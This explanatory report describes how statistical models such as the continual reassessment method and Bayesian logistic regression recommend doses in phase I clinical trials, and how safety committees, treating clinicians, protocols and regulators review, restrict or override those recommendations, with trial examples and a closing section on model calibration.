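# Clinician review of model-recommended doses in clinical trials

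## How a model recommends the next dose

In some clinical trials, a statistical model proposes the dose for the next patients, and a clinician or committee accepts, changes or refuses it. In this report, "recommendation" means the dose the model proposes, and "decision" means the dose the responsible people order. Most experience with this arrangement comes from phase I cancer trials, which give a new drug, often for the first time in humans, to small groups of patients at rising doses.

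### Phase I trials and the 3+3 rule

Investigators run a phase I trial to find a dose that later trials can use. For decades they looked for the highest dose patients could tolerate. *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to chemotherapy, where investigators raised the dose step by step until too many patients had intolerable side effects.

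The side effects that count against a dose are called dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). Each trial's protocol defines them in advance. According to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024), the definition usually covers events of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Protocols add their own exceptions, such as nausea or fever that doctors can quickly control.

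Investigators also have to set a target toxicity level, which is how much of this risk they will accept. It depends on how ill the patients are and what other treatments they have. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) puts it between 20% and 35% in most trials, and up to 40% in a few. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose whose probability of a DLT is closest to the target. The name is a little misleading, because with a target of 25%, about one patient in four will have a severe side effect at the MTD.

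Patients enter in small cohorts, usually of one to three, because the first people to take a dose provide the only human evidence about it, and the team wants their results before exposing anyone else. Wheeler and colleagues note that cohorts of one give a design the best operating characteristics, meaning how often it finds the right dose and how many patients it overdoses across many simulated trials. Trials with cohorts of three finish sooner. Safety rules can override both considerations. Since two first-in-human disasters, with the antibody TGN1412 and the enzyme inhibitor BIA 10-2474, trials that dose two or more patients in a cohort must have monitoring measures.

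The most common way of moving between doses, the 3+3 rule, doesn't use a model. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the next three receive the next higher dose. If one has a DLT, three more patients receive the same dose, and escalation resumes only if none of them has a DLT. If two patients at a dose have DLTs, whether among the first three or all six, escalation ends and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

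The procedure is popular largely because it is simple enough to fit on an index card. However, each step ignores the results from every dose except the current one. The procedure also has no target DLT risk, so the final dose can carry a risk far from what the clinicians would have chosen.

### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method (CRM), which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher published in 1990, fits one curve to the results of all patients so far. It has four parts.

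Before the trial, clinicians guess the DLT probability at each dose. The model starts from this list of guesses, called the skeleton. The probabilities must rise with the dose, but the team can take them from animal work, earlier trials or a related drug. For a leukaemia trial of ssHHT, a semi-synthetic form of homoharringtonine, the investigators took 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50% from Chinese experience with the non-synthetic form.

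Next comes a rule for bending the guess. The simplest version of the CRM raises every skeleton value to the same power, *a*:

estimated DLT probability at a dose = (skeleton value at that dose)^*a*

A power of 1 leaves the skeleton unchanged. Because the skeleton's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a power above 1 lowers them all, making the drug look safer than expected, and a power below 1 raises them all. The same power applies to every dose, so a DLT at the second dose also changes the estimate for the third, even if no patient has taken it. This version of the model uses the skeleton values in place of the doses in milligrams.

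The update finds the power that best fits the results. For each candidate value of *a*, the curve gives the probability *p* of a DLT at each patient's dose. The probability of that patient's observed outcome is *p* if the patient had a DLT and 1 − *p* if not. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities across all patients, and maximum likelihood picks the *a* that makes it largest.

Maximum likelihood gives no sensible estimate until the trial has at least one patient with a DLT and one without. With no DLTs, a larger power always fits better, so the estimated DLT risk falls to zero at every dose. Trials that use maximum likelihood therefore begin with a simple escalation rule and switch to the model at the first DLT. In a trial of rViscumin, a plant protein tested in solid tumours, ten patients were treated one at a time at doses increasing from 10 to 3,200 ng/kg before the eleventh,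 at 4,000 ng/kg, had a DLT.

The Bayesian alternative puts a prior distribution on the power, which expresses how far the true toxicity rates might lie from the skeleton, and combines it with the likelihood. The resulting posterior distribution gives an estimate from the first patient onward. Trials use both versions, but the sources disagree about which is the original. Brock's guide to his dose-finding software, *Continual Reassessment Method* (2023), describes the 1990 design as Bayesian, while *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that the CRM is not Bayesian as such, since it can run without an explicit prior.

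The last step is to choose a dose, usually the one whose estimated DLT probability is closest to the target. A more cautious rule chooses the closest only from doses whose estimated probability does not exceed the target. This spares some patients an overdose but may take longer to reach the MTD.

### A worked example

The following trial is invented. It has three doses, a skeleton of 10%, 25% and 40%, and a target of 25%. Three patients took dose 1 without a DLT. A starting rule then moved the trial to dose 2, where one of three patients had a DLT. The likelihood of these six results is

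(1 − 0.10^*a*)³ × 0.25^*a* × (1 − 0.25^*a*)²

The first factor covers the three patients at dose 1, the second covers the patient at dose 2 who had the DLT, and the third covers the other two patients at dose 2. Trying a few powers shows how the fit works.

| Power *a* | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 50% | 63% | 0.040 |
| 1 (the skeleton) | 10% | 25% | 40% | 0.103 |
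| 1.09 (best fit) | 8% | 22% | 37% | 0.104 |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 16% | 0.053 |

The best power is about 1.09, and the estimates for doses 1, 2 and 3 become 8%, 22% and 37%. Dose 2 is closest to the target, at 3 percentage points away, compared with 12 for dose 3 and 17 for dose 1, so the model recommends staying at dose 2.

The fit barely changes the skeleton because the skeleton implied about 1.05 DLTs among these six patients, and one occurred. The power of 2 in the last row describes a much milder drug, for which dose 3 would be below the target. The results are still half as likely under that power as under the best fit, so six patients leave much uncertain about the drug's toxicity.

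The team can also work out in advance what the model will recommend after the next cohort. Suppose three more patients take dose 2.

| DLTs among the next three | Power *a* | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 4% | 14% | 27% | Dose 3 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 11% | 26% | 41% | Dose 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20% | 37% | 52% | Dose 1 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 30% | 48% | 62% | Dose 1 |

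Statisticians call such a list the dose transition pathways. Wheeler and colleagues recommend drawing it up before the trial starts, so that clinicians can spot model behaviour they dislike while there is still time to change the design.

In the second row, the CRM and the 3+3 rule recommend different doses. Two DLTs in six patients at dose 2 would end a 3+3 trial and make dose 1 the MTD. The CRM estimate for dose 2 is 26%, close to the 25% the investigators said they would accept, so the model recommends treating more patients at that dose. Nine patients are too few to show which dose is right, but only the CRM takes the 25% target into account.

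On its own, a CRM can also escalate doses very quickly. In the ssHHT trial, as Wheeler and colleagues recount it, three patients took the lowest of five doses, 0.5 mg/m² a day, without a DLT. The model then recommended the highest dose, 6 mg, which was twelve times as large. The investigators were uncomfortable with that and gave 3 mg instead. This was an override, meaning a decision that differs from the recommendation for reasons the protocol's automatic rules do not cover. The trial ended after 18 patients with 5 mg as the MTD. Four of the twelve patients at that dose had DLTs. The final estimate of DLT risk at 6 mg was 53%, well over the 33% target. In hindsight the investigators seem to have been right, although no patient took 6 mg and the estimate stayed close to the 50% that the skeleton had assumed for that dose.

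Designers now usually try to prevent such leaps. Wheeler and colleagues advise starting no higher than the likely MTD in the skeleton and never skipping an untested dose when escalating. They also advise stopping the trial if there is a high chance, say 90%, that even the lowest dose exceeds the target. Some designs forbid a higher dose straight after a DLT. When such a rule blocks the model's first choice, nobody has overridden the model, because the rule is part of the protocol.

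### A second parameter and a limit on overdosing

The power curve is rigid because one parameter sets both how toxic the drug is and how quickly the risk rises with dose. The Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) uses one parameter for the risk at a chosen reference dose and another for how steeply the risk rises with dose. In its usual form, the log-odds of a DLT are linear in the logarithm of the dose, so the actual amounts of drug matter here.

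A second parameter can change the recommendation. Brock runs several models on the same six made-up patients, with five doses, a skeleton of 5%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 60%, and a target of 25%. The two patients at dose 2 and the two at dose 3 have no DLT, but both patients at dose 4 do. The power curve estimates 22% for dose 2 and 31% for dose 3, so it recommends dose 2. A two-parameter logistic model estimates 23% for dose 3 and recommends that dose instead. Both models' prior assumptions look reasonable. Brock also computes the probability that each dose is the MTD, and it is at most 39% for every dose under either model.

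Wheeler and colleagues report that one-parameter models tend to escalate the dose faster and find the maximum tolerated dose more efficiently, but carry a higher risk of dose-limiting toxicities. They add that two-parameter models usually fit the whole dose-toxicity curve better but need more data before their estimates stabilize.

Most BLRM trials differ from a plain CRM in using escalation with overdose control. The basic CRM rule uses one estimated DLT rate per dose and picks the dose whose estimate is closest to the target. It treats an estimate of 25% the same whether it comes after three patients or thirty. Overdose control also uses the spread of the posterior distribution. For each dose, the statistician computes the probability that the true DLT rate is above a ceiling, and excludes every dose for which that probability is too high.

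In the original rule, the ceiling is the target DLT rate, so the limit applies to the probability that a dose exceeds the MTD. BLRM trials often set the ceiling somewhat higher. *Guiding Oncology Dose-Escalation Trials*, a manual for BLRM software by Bean, Weber and Widmer, gives the standard version, in which a dose is allowed only if the posterior probability that its DLT rate exceeds 33% is no more than 25%.

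In Brock's six-patient example, the power curve gives a 12% probability that the DLT rate exceeds the 25% target at dose 1, 36% at dose 2 and 60% at dose 3. The plain CRM recommends dose 2, but a 25% limit on the probability of exceeding the target would allow only dose 1. As more patients are treated safely, the distribution narrows and the limit allows higher doses, so it restricts the trial most when there is the least data. The limit works properly only if the spread of the distribution reflects the actual uncertainty, and a badly chosen skeleton or prior can make the spread too narrow or too wide.

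The doses that survive the limit and the protocol's other safety rules form the admissible set. People may choose within it.

A BLRM can also use results from outside the trial. Bean and colleagues give an example of a trial that tests two drugs in combination after earlier trials tested each drug alone. While the combination trial was running, one of the single-drug trials treated more patients at several doses without a DLT. Adding those patients to the model raised the highest admissible dose of the *other* drug in the combination. The model gives outside data less weight the more the trials seem to differ. Outside data can also count against a dose, as when a separate trial of the combination later in the example reports numerous toxicities, which are added to the model.

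### Interval designs and the spread of models

Refitting a curve after every cohort requires a statistician and software. Interval designs need only one calculation, done before the trial, which produces a table for the clinicians. In the best-known interval design, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), the team compares the share of patients with DLTs at the current dose with two boundaries. For a target of 25%, the usual settings put these boundaries near 20% and 30%. The team raises the dose if the share is below the lower boundary, lowers it if the share is above the upper one, and otherwise keeps it the same. Li and colleagues summarise comparisons in which interval designs clearly outperformed the 3+3 rule and performed about as well as models that refit a curve.

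All of these methods have spread slowly. Wheeler and colleagues cite reviews in which model-based designs made up 1.6% of phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006, and 5.4% of those published between 2008 and 2014. Among the cancer trials that Li and colleagues collected from 2020 to 2022, 74% still used the 3+3 rule. Riviere and colleagues report that 6.4% of the trials in that sample used a model-based design and 4.6% used an interval design or something similar. They also cite a study of protocols from 2017 to 2023 in which the two kinds together made up 19%.

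The shares are very different in one set of recent protocols, from 2021 to 2024, where Riviere and colleagues report 40% for the 3+3 rule and 32% for BOIN. These figures do not represent the whole field. According to Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025), the study came from the Sarah Cannon Research Institute, which runs a large network of phase I trials and wanted to see how practice there was changing. Subbiah, one of the study's authors, reports in a post titled *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* that it covered 367 trials and that Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75%. The 75% presumably includes BOIN, so it does not mean that three quarters of the trials refitted a curve after each cohort. Some of the gap between 74% and 40% may simply reflect newer practice, since protocols run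 years ahead of publications. However, *Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trial Design of Anti-Cancer Agents*, by Cho, Bok and colleagues (2025), found that 3+3 was still the most common design in the phase I trials of the 143 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2024.

In 2021 the FDA designated BOIN fit for purpose for finding the MTD. Riviere and colleagues think this may have encouraged sponsors to use it, but that easy-to-use software could explain the rise in its use equally well. Models that refit a curve have been adopted less readily. Li and colleagues write that many practitioners regard the output of these models as coming from a black box. Wheeler and colleagues list among the barriers a fear that clinicians cannot override the recommendation, though the ssHHT investigators evidently felt able to do so.

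### What goes into the calculation, and what stays out

A standard CRM uses only the dose level each patient received and whether the patient had a DLT, coded as 1 or 0. Brock's software takes an entire six-patient trial as the string "2NN 3NN 4TT", where the numbers are dose levels, N means no toxicity and T means toxicity. The BLRM uses the same information as counts of patients and DLTs at each dose. Trials also produce few DLTs. In 99% of the trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, ten or fewer patients had a DLT, and about half of the dose-escalation trials never reached an MTD.

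The standard model codes each patient as 1 for a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) or 0 for none, which leaves out much of the clinical detail. A grade 3 rash that clears up in a week and a death from liver failure are both coded 1 if the protocol counts both as DLTs, while five patients with exhausting grade 2 diarrhoea are each coded 0. The model also omits the organ affected, the patient's age and earlier treatment, and the amount of drug in the blood. It assumes that each patient's outcome is complete, so a side effect that appears after the observation period is not counted unless the trial uses a model that weights patients by how long doctors have followed them.

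The model also receives no information on whether the drug works. This matters more for newer cancer drugs, whose benefit can level off well below the MTD, and it is the main reason the FDA launched Project Optimus in 2021 to make companies compare doses on benefit as well as harm. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the example of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug. The agency first approved it at 960 mg a day, but a later randomised comparison showed responses at 240 mg too. Statisticians have built models that accept toxicity grades, tumour response, blood levels or patient characteristics, but using them is often difficult in practice. Riviere and colleagues point out that response data and blood measurements may not be ready when the team has to choose the next dose.

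Even the 1 or 0 that records whether a patient had a DLT depends on human judgement. In the rViscumin trial, patient 11 had severe weakness at 4,000 ng/kg, which was recorded as a DLT and started the model-based stage. When patient 26 later had a DLT at 4,800 ng/kg, the safety review committee, which decides on each dose change, met to choose the next dose. The committee noted that patient 11's weakness had resolved on the day it appeared and recoded it as no DLT. This lowered the model's estimates of DLT probability, and patient 27 received 5,600 ng/kg, a higher dose immediately after a DLT. That dose became the MTD when the trial closed after 37 patients, with an estimated DLT probability of 16% (95% confidence interval 6% to 44%).

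The patients' records still contain the details that the coding leaves out. Wheeler and colleagues recommend giving the committee a table of every adverse event, by type and grade, alongside the model's estimates. They list toxicity that falls short of a DLT as a reason for choosing a dose other than the one the model recommends.

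## Who reviews the recommendation and what they may change

The safety review committee is only one of the human checks on a dose. Before the trial, clinicians write rules that limit which doses the model can recommend. During the trial, each patient's own doctor decides whether that patient should take the dose, and in some trials an independent board reviews the results as they come in. The term "human oversight" covers all of these checks, although the people involved act at different times, see different information and have different powers.

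### Four kinds of oversight

| Check | Who acts | When | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the protocol | Clinicians and statisticians who design the trial | Before the first patient | Earlier data on the drug and simulated trials | Rule out doses and fix the conditions for stopping |
| Safety review committee | Usually investigators, sponsor physicians and a statistician | After each cohort | All patients' side effects, the model's estimates and its recommendation | Choose the next dose, repeat the current one or stop |
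| Treating clinician | The doctor responsible for the patient | Before and during treatment | One patient's symptoms, test results and history | Withhold, delay or reduce that patient's dose, or end treatment |
| Independent monitoring board | Clinicians and statisticians from outside the trial | At set intervals, or when a safety concern arises | Results for all patients, by treatment group | Advise the sponsor to change, pause or stop the trial |

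The protocol's rules apply even if nobody notices a problem. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* (Ewings, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians set such rules for a trial of the antiviral molnupiravir in AGILE, a UK trial platform for COVID-19 treatments. The doses were 300, 400, 600 and 800 mg twice a day. The clinicians agreed that the trial could skip a dose level but never more than double the current dose, so it could go from 300 to 600 mg but not from 300 to 800 mg.

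Suppose 800 mg had been the best dose by the model's estimates after the first cohort. The doubling rule would have reduced the recommendation to 600 mg, which would not have been an override. If the committee had then ordered 400 mg because several patients were vomiting, though not badly enough to count as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), it would have overridden the model but stayed within the admissible set. Ordering 800 mg would have broken a rule that everyone had accepted before the trial.

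The treating clinician can give a patient less of the drug, or none, but normally can't give more than the cohort's dose. Protocols usually include dose-reduction rules for individual patients, and a clinician who follows them is not overriding the model. The treating clinician also influences the model's next recommendation, because they are usually the first to grade a side effect and judge whether the drug caused it. If they attribute a patient's severe weakness to the cancer, it may never enter the model as a dose-limiting toxicity.

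Most phase I cancer trials have no independent monitoring board. Their investigators already know every patient's dose and meet after each cohort. Boards matter more in large blinded trials, where the people running the trial must not see how each treatment group is doing. The board can see those results, but it usually only advises the sponsor.

### One review cycle in AGILE

AGILE, a COVID-19 trial, used a two-parameter model and a limit on overdosing, as many phase I cancer trials do. Unlike those trials, it had a control group that received standard care alone, because the symptoms of COVID-19 were hard to tell apart from side effects. The investigators used the model to estimate the *additional* DLT risk from molnupiravir.

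The clinicians set the target at 20 percentage points above standard care and were content with anything from 15 to 25. They considered more than 30 points unacceptable. The model excluded any dose with at least a 25% probability of reaching 30 points, then recommended the remaining dose most likely to result in 15 to 25 points.

Each cohort had six patients, four on molnupiravir and two on standard care. Treatment lasted five or six days. The data were ready for review once the last patient in the cohort had completed seven days of follow-up.

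Statisticians at the trials unit then updated the model. They had results within hours because they had already received the code from the specialists who designed the model, tested it and linked it to the trial database. To guard against programming errors, a statistician outside the unit ran a second analysis with separate code, using only the number of patients and DLTs in each group. This second analysis could not reveal a misclassified side effect, because both analyses started from the same DLT counts.

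The results went into a report whose layout the team had agreed before recruitment. For each dose, it gave the estimated DLT risk, the added risk over standard care, and the probability that this added risk was at least 30 percentage points. It also showed the dose-toxicity curve with its margins of uncertainty, the recommended dose, and the probability that this dose was in the target range.

The committee saw two versions of these results, one based on everything known about each patient and one based on only the first seven days. The seven-day version made the comparison between groups fairer, because patients from earlier cohorts had been followed for up to 28 days and so had more time to develop a DLT.

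At the meeting, a trial statistician presented the report, and a committee member who specialised in these designs helped to interpret it. The team had trained the clinical members to read the output and gave them brief reminders at later meetings. The committee could raise, lower or repeat the dose, stop the trial, or recommend a dose for phase II. Ewings and colleagues state that the committee did not have to follow the model.

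At one review, the committee considered a patient who had taken only two of the ten planned doses, for reasons other than a DLT. Under the protocol, this patient still counted. Coding the patient as "no DLT" would make the drug look safer than it was, because the model could not account for the eight missed doses. The statisticians therefore ran the model with the patient coded as having no DLT, with the patient coded as having one, and without the patient. The choice made little difference to the results or the committee's decision.

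The committee made its last decision after one cohort had taken the highest dose, 800 mg. Nobody in the trial had had a DLT. The model recommended 800 mg for the next cohort, but its designers had not given it the option to recommend ending phase I. During the meeting, the statisticians entered every possible result for another six patients into the model. It would recommend a lower dose only if all four patients on molnupiravir had DLTs and neither control patient did. The committee thought this very unlikely, so it ended phase I and recommended 800 mg for phase II. This hardly counts as an override, since the committee kept the recommended dose and took a step that the model could not propose.

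The what-if results showed that one more cohort would probably not change the recommendation. They did not show that 800 mg was safe, because an overconfident prior can also keep the recommendation from changing. Only four patients had taken the dose. If its true DLT risk had been 40%, compared with the 10% the designers assumed for standard care, there would still have been a 13% chance of seeing no DLTs in four patients. The committee had more evidence than this calculation uses, because the model also drew on the patients at lower doses.

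A committee that can overrule the model's recommendation is valuable because even a well-designed model can fail to stop a trial of a dangerous drug. Before the trial, the statisticians simulated a drug that caused dose-limiting toxicities in half of patients at the lowest dose and in more at every higher one. The design stopped the trial in 70% of the simulations, and people would have had to stop it in the other 30%.

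Ewings and colleagues report that the clinicians became more confident in the model as its output matched their intuitions. But the trial had no dose-limiting toxicities, so the committee never faced a recommendation it had strong reason to distrust. AGILE is a good example of how to run a review, but it offers little evidence on whether a committee would catch a bad recommendation.

The committee could change the dose but not the trial's objective. Ewings and colleagues advise against changing the target, the range around it or the overdose limit after the first analysis, because this changes the objective. They also strongly discourage adjusting the prior at that stage, since the results might influence the adjustment. They are more open to changing the cohort size and the maximum number of patients. A team can also add a dose, provided it first simulates how the model will behave.

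### Dose transition pathways

AGILE's statisticians worked out the possible next results at a meeting late in the trial. Dose transition pathways set out such possibilities before the first patient enters. The second table in the previous section's worked example is one, though it covers only one cohort.

A cohort of three can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 DLTs, so two cohorts have 16 possible pathways, three have 64 and ten have more than a million. *Dose Transition Pathways* (Yap, Billingham and colleagues, 2017) suggests listing the pathways for the first three cohorts, when data are scarcest and clinicians are most likely to disagree with the model, and then updating the list every few cohorts.

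The Viola trial used the method in patients whose acute myeloid leukaemia had returned after a stem cell transplant. It aimed to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) of lenalidomide given with a fixed dose of azacitidine. The trial had seven dose levels, numbered from −2 to 4, and started at level 0 with a target toxicity level of 20%. The statisticians first chose a continual reassessment method (CRM) design that performed well in simulations, and then showed the investigators all 64 pathways for the first three cohorts.

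The investigators agreed with the model on when to raise, lower or repeat the dose. But if two of the first three patients had DLTs at level 0, the model would estimate a high risk even at level −2, which no patient had yet received, and a strict safety rule could then end the trial. The investigators wanted to try level −2 first, because patients there would receive azacitidine alone, and to stop only if at least two of the first three patients at that level had DLTs.

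The statisticians worked backwards from these wishes to a rule that stopped the trial if there was more than a 72% chance that the true DLT rate at the lowest dose was above 30%. Yap and colleagues call this a reverse-engineered decision. They advise rerunning the simulations after such a change, especially for a drug that is too toxic at every dose, because a rule that suits the clinicians may still perform badly on average.

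The model's recommendations in such a trial are not binding, but Yap and colleagues warn that repeatedly departing from them would undermine confidence in the model. Settling disagreements in advance helps to avoid this. It also lets clinicians consider a case such as two dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in three patients, and compare it with the other pathways, before a patient is waiting for a decision.

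The pathways can also save time. In the hypothetical trial from the previous section, the model would recommend dose 1 if two or three of the next three patients had DLTs. Once two patients had DLTs, the team would know the recommendation without waiting for the third patient's result.

Pathways have two weaknesses. First, they contain only DLT counts, so a committee that agreed to a pathway in advance might reasonably refuse to follow it once it knew how serious the DLTs were. Second, if a model is tuned until clinicians are happy with its pathways, its agreement with the committee during the trial is less informative, because the committee's views may already be built into the model.

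### From advice to automatic allocation

One way to compare the autonomy of these systems is by what happens if nobody acts. In AGILE and Viola, the model's output was advice and a person had to order a dose, so the next cohort would wait until someone did.

A Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) with an overdose limit typically restricts the committee's choice more. The committee can pick any dose in the admissible set, and often picks one below the highest, but the protocol doesn't allow it to go above the limit. Since the main danger in a phase I trial is giving too much too soon, this arrangement makes sense as long as the model's probabilities are sound.

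Clinician review is most limited in trials where a computer allocates the dose and the patient receives it unless somebody intervenes. The two best-known examples, AWARD-5 and ASTIN, are not phase I cancer trials, so they are only indirect evidence about dose escalation.

AWARD-5 tested dulaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. Its first stage compared seven doses with a placebo and an existing drug, sitagliptin. Every two weeks, a computer recalculated new patients' chances of receiving each dose. The calculation used a score that combined the effects on blood sugar, weight, heart rate and blood pressure, so more patients received the doses that scored well. After about 200 patients, the trial carried two doses, 0.75 and 1.5 mg, into its larger second stage.

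No committee approved individual allocations, and the patients and their doctors didn't know what each patient was getting. An independent board monitored the unblinded results. The most contestable judgement was how much weight loss, for example, would make up for a faster heart rate. People decided this beforehand, and the score used for every patient reflected their decision.

ASTIN tested an experimental drug, UK-279,276, in people who had had a stroke within the previous six hours. For each new patient, a computer chose a placebo or one of 15 doses, whichever was expected to give the most information about the dose-response curve. The main outcome was recovery after 90 days. That was too long to wait, so the model predicted it from each patient's early progress. The trial enrolled 966 patients and ended early because the drug showed no benefit.

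A committee could not have met before each allocation in ASTIN, since patients needed treatment within hours. The treating doctors had little to review because they did not know the dose. Each patient received it in one short infusion, so there was no later dose to reduce, but the doctors could decline to enrol a patient or stop the infusion. The independent board saw the accumulating results and could advise stopping the trial, but the patients behind those results had already received their doses.

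Automatic allocation was easier to defend in these trials than it would be in a first-in-human trial, because earlier studies had already looked at how well people tolerated both drugs. The main open question was which dose worked best. A poor allocation would usually give a participant a less useful dose, whereas in a phase I cancer trial it could give them a dangerous one.

### What regulators require

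The binding rules contain little about models. US regulations require the protocol for a phase I trial to describe the dosing plan, which can be a method for determining the dose. Investigators must follow the protocol and can depart from it without an ethics board's prior approval only to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation also requires investigators to follow the protocol and provides for urgent safety measures.

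Whether a committee may legally override the model's recommendation depends mostly on the protocol. If the protocol presents the recommendation as advice, a committee that chooses a different admissible dose is still following the protocol. If the protocol makes the recommendation binding, the committee needs an amendment to choose a different dose, unless patients are in immediate danger. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also put a trial on hold, whatever the model or the committee recommends.

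Neither set of rules requires an independent board for most trials. US regulations do demand one for emergency research without informed consent.

The main international standard for running trials is ICH E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings regulators and drug companies together. ICH finalised it in January 2025. It has applied since July 2025 in the EU, where the law requires sponsors to take ICH guidelines into account. The FDA published it that September as guidance, which is not law. Under E6(R3), a qualified physician has overall responsibility for medical care and decisions related to the trial. A sponsor can also set up an independent committee to review the data and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. ICH does not set a procedure for reviewing a dose that a model recommends.

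Several newer documents deal more directly with adaptive designs, Bayesian methods and AI, but they do not bind anyone:

- ICH released E20, on adaptive designs, as a draft in June 2025. It concentrates on confirmatory trials, the large trials meant to prove that a drug works, so it is closer to the second stage of AWARD-5 than to a phase I trial.
- The FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in January 2026. It is mainly about using them for a trial's principal evidence of benefit and safety, not about choosing the next cohort's dose.
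- The FDA published draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions in January 2025, and still described it as a draft in April 2026.
- The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. They are broad statements, such as that AI should be human-centric and have a clearly defined use.

The FDA's 2025 draft on AI is the most relevant to clinician review. The FDA proposes to judge a model's risk by how much its output contributes to a decision, compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. By this reasoning, a model that advises a committee carries less risk than one that allocates doses itself, but only if the committee weighs the other evidence. If the committee approves whatever the model recommends, the model has as much influence as one that allocates doses itself.

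### US pilots and programmes in 2026

The FDA may soon have more such models to assess. Its *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information*, published on 29 April 2026, asks for comments on a proposed pilot of AI in early trials and lists dose escalation among the uses. The legal definition of AI in the notice covers machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations for objectives set by humans. Read literally, this could include software that refits a CRM curve, though the agency doesn't address the point.

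Some of the agency's questions bear on clinician review. It asks how to measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions, and how to tell whether AI changes the rates of side effects or protocol deviations. Agreement alone would be a poor measure of success, because a committee can agree with a model when both are wrong. The agency also asks what role investigators and patient groups should have in governing AI. It does not ask who should be able to refuse a dose that an AI system recommends.

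FDA (2026) extended the 29 May deadline for comments. According to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, people from industry and universities asked the agency to explain the pilot's purpose and to create a governance structure with specific goals. FDA's request for comments sets no requirements for trials already under way.

A related FDA project lets the agency's scientists see trial results as they arrive. TechTarget's *FDA moves toward real-time review of clinical trial data* describes two early examples, both cancer trials. The FDA had already received and checked data from AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma. The final sites for Amgen's trial in small-cell lung cancer were still being chosen. Mondaq's *FDA makes moves to modernize drug development clinical trial paradigm* describes the Amgen trial as phase 1b.

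The FDA presented these trials as groundwork for the wider AI pilot, and planned to publish selection criteria in July 2026 and choose participants in August. Real-time access could help the agency notice a dangerous dose sooner. It could also make it less clear who is responsible if a committee assumes the FDA would have reported any problem.

The FDA has also tried to shorten the time before a first-in-human trial begins. In June, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a pilot in which drug companies would prepare their applications with research institutions. BioSpace reports that a pilot with this aim opened for applications in September. It does not address the review of doses after the first.

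The most ambitious plan is SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) launched on 30 September through its research agency ARPA-H. ExecutiveGov's *HHS Unveils SURPASS Program to Modernize Clinical Trials* describes three parts. The first would simulate a trial's results before it starts, using predictive models such as digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients. The second would let researchers analyse the results validly at any time and adjust the trial quickly. The third would use AI agents to set up trials, add treatment arms, and collect and clean data.

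Being able to analyze the data at any moment would change the review cycle. In AGILE, the committee met after every six patients, and the team knew in advance when people would look at the data. If a model can update after each new result, somebody must decide which updates need a meeting and which can take effect without one. The AI agents could also affect dosing, even if they never choose a dose. If one miscoded a side effect while cleaning the data, the error could reach both the model and the committee's report.

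Doctors for America, a physicians' group, raised a similar worry in its 5 October statement, *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026). The group objected that the government had not told the public how it would validate the models or audit AI systems that handle safety reports. It also warned that trials with fewer participants could miss rare or delayed harms.

SURPASS is still at the proposal stage. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (26 October 2026) lists a 6 November event for potential applicants and a 30 November deadline for proposal summaries.

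An earlier ARPA-H programme, ADAPT, is closer to use with patients. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Clinical trials for ARPA-H’s ADAPT Program set to begin using AI models* announced that machine-learning models would help select treatments for patients in the programme's cancer trials. The models help choose treatments, not doses, but doctors will likewise have to decide when to refuse a recommendation.

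## When the model's stated uncertainty is wrong

A safety review committee and the overdose limit in a Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) both rely on the model's probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the committee can follow every rule and still approve a bad dose for patients.

### What calibration means

A dose-finding model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. When it estimates a 20% risk of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), about one in five patients at such doses has a DLT. Among doses that it gives a 25% probability of having a true DLT rate above 33%, about a quarter have a rate that high.

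Suppose the true DLT rate at some dose is 40%. A model that estimates 20%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 50%, is wrong about the rate, but its interval includes the true value, and a committee that reads it knows the dose may be dangerous. A model that gives the same estimate with an interval from 15% to 25% is overconfident. The committee gets no warning, and an overdose limit would not rule out the dose. A third model might estimate 35% with an interval from 8% to 70%. An interval that wide is little help in choosing a dose, but it may fairly reflect how uncertain the rate is after only a handful of patients.

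Intervals that reflect the real uncertainty are very wide in phase I trials. If one of six patients has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) and there is no other evidence, the usual 95% interval for the true DLT rate runs from 0.4% to 64%. A model narrows the interval by using data from patients at other doses and the team's prior beliefs, so the narrower interval is only as reliable as the curve that links the doses.

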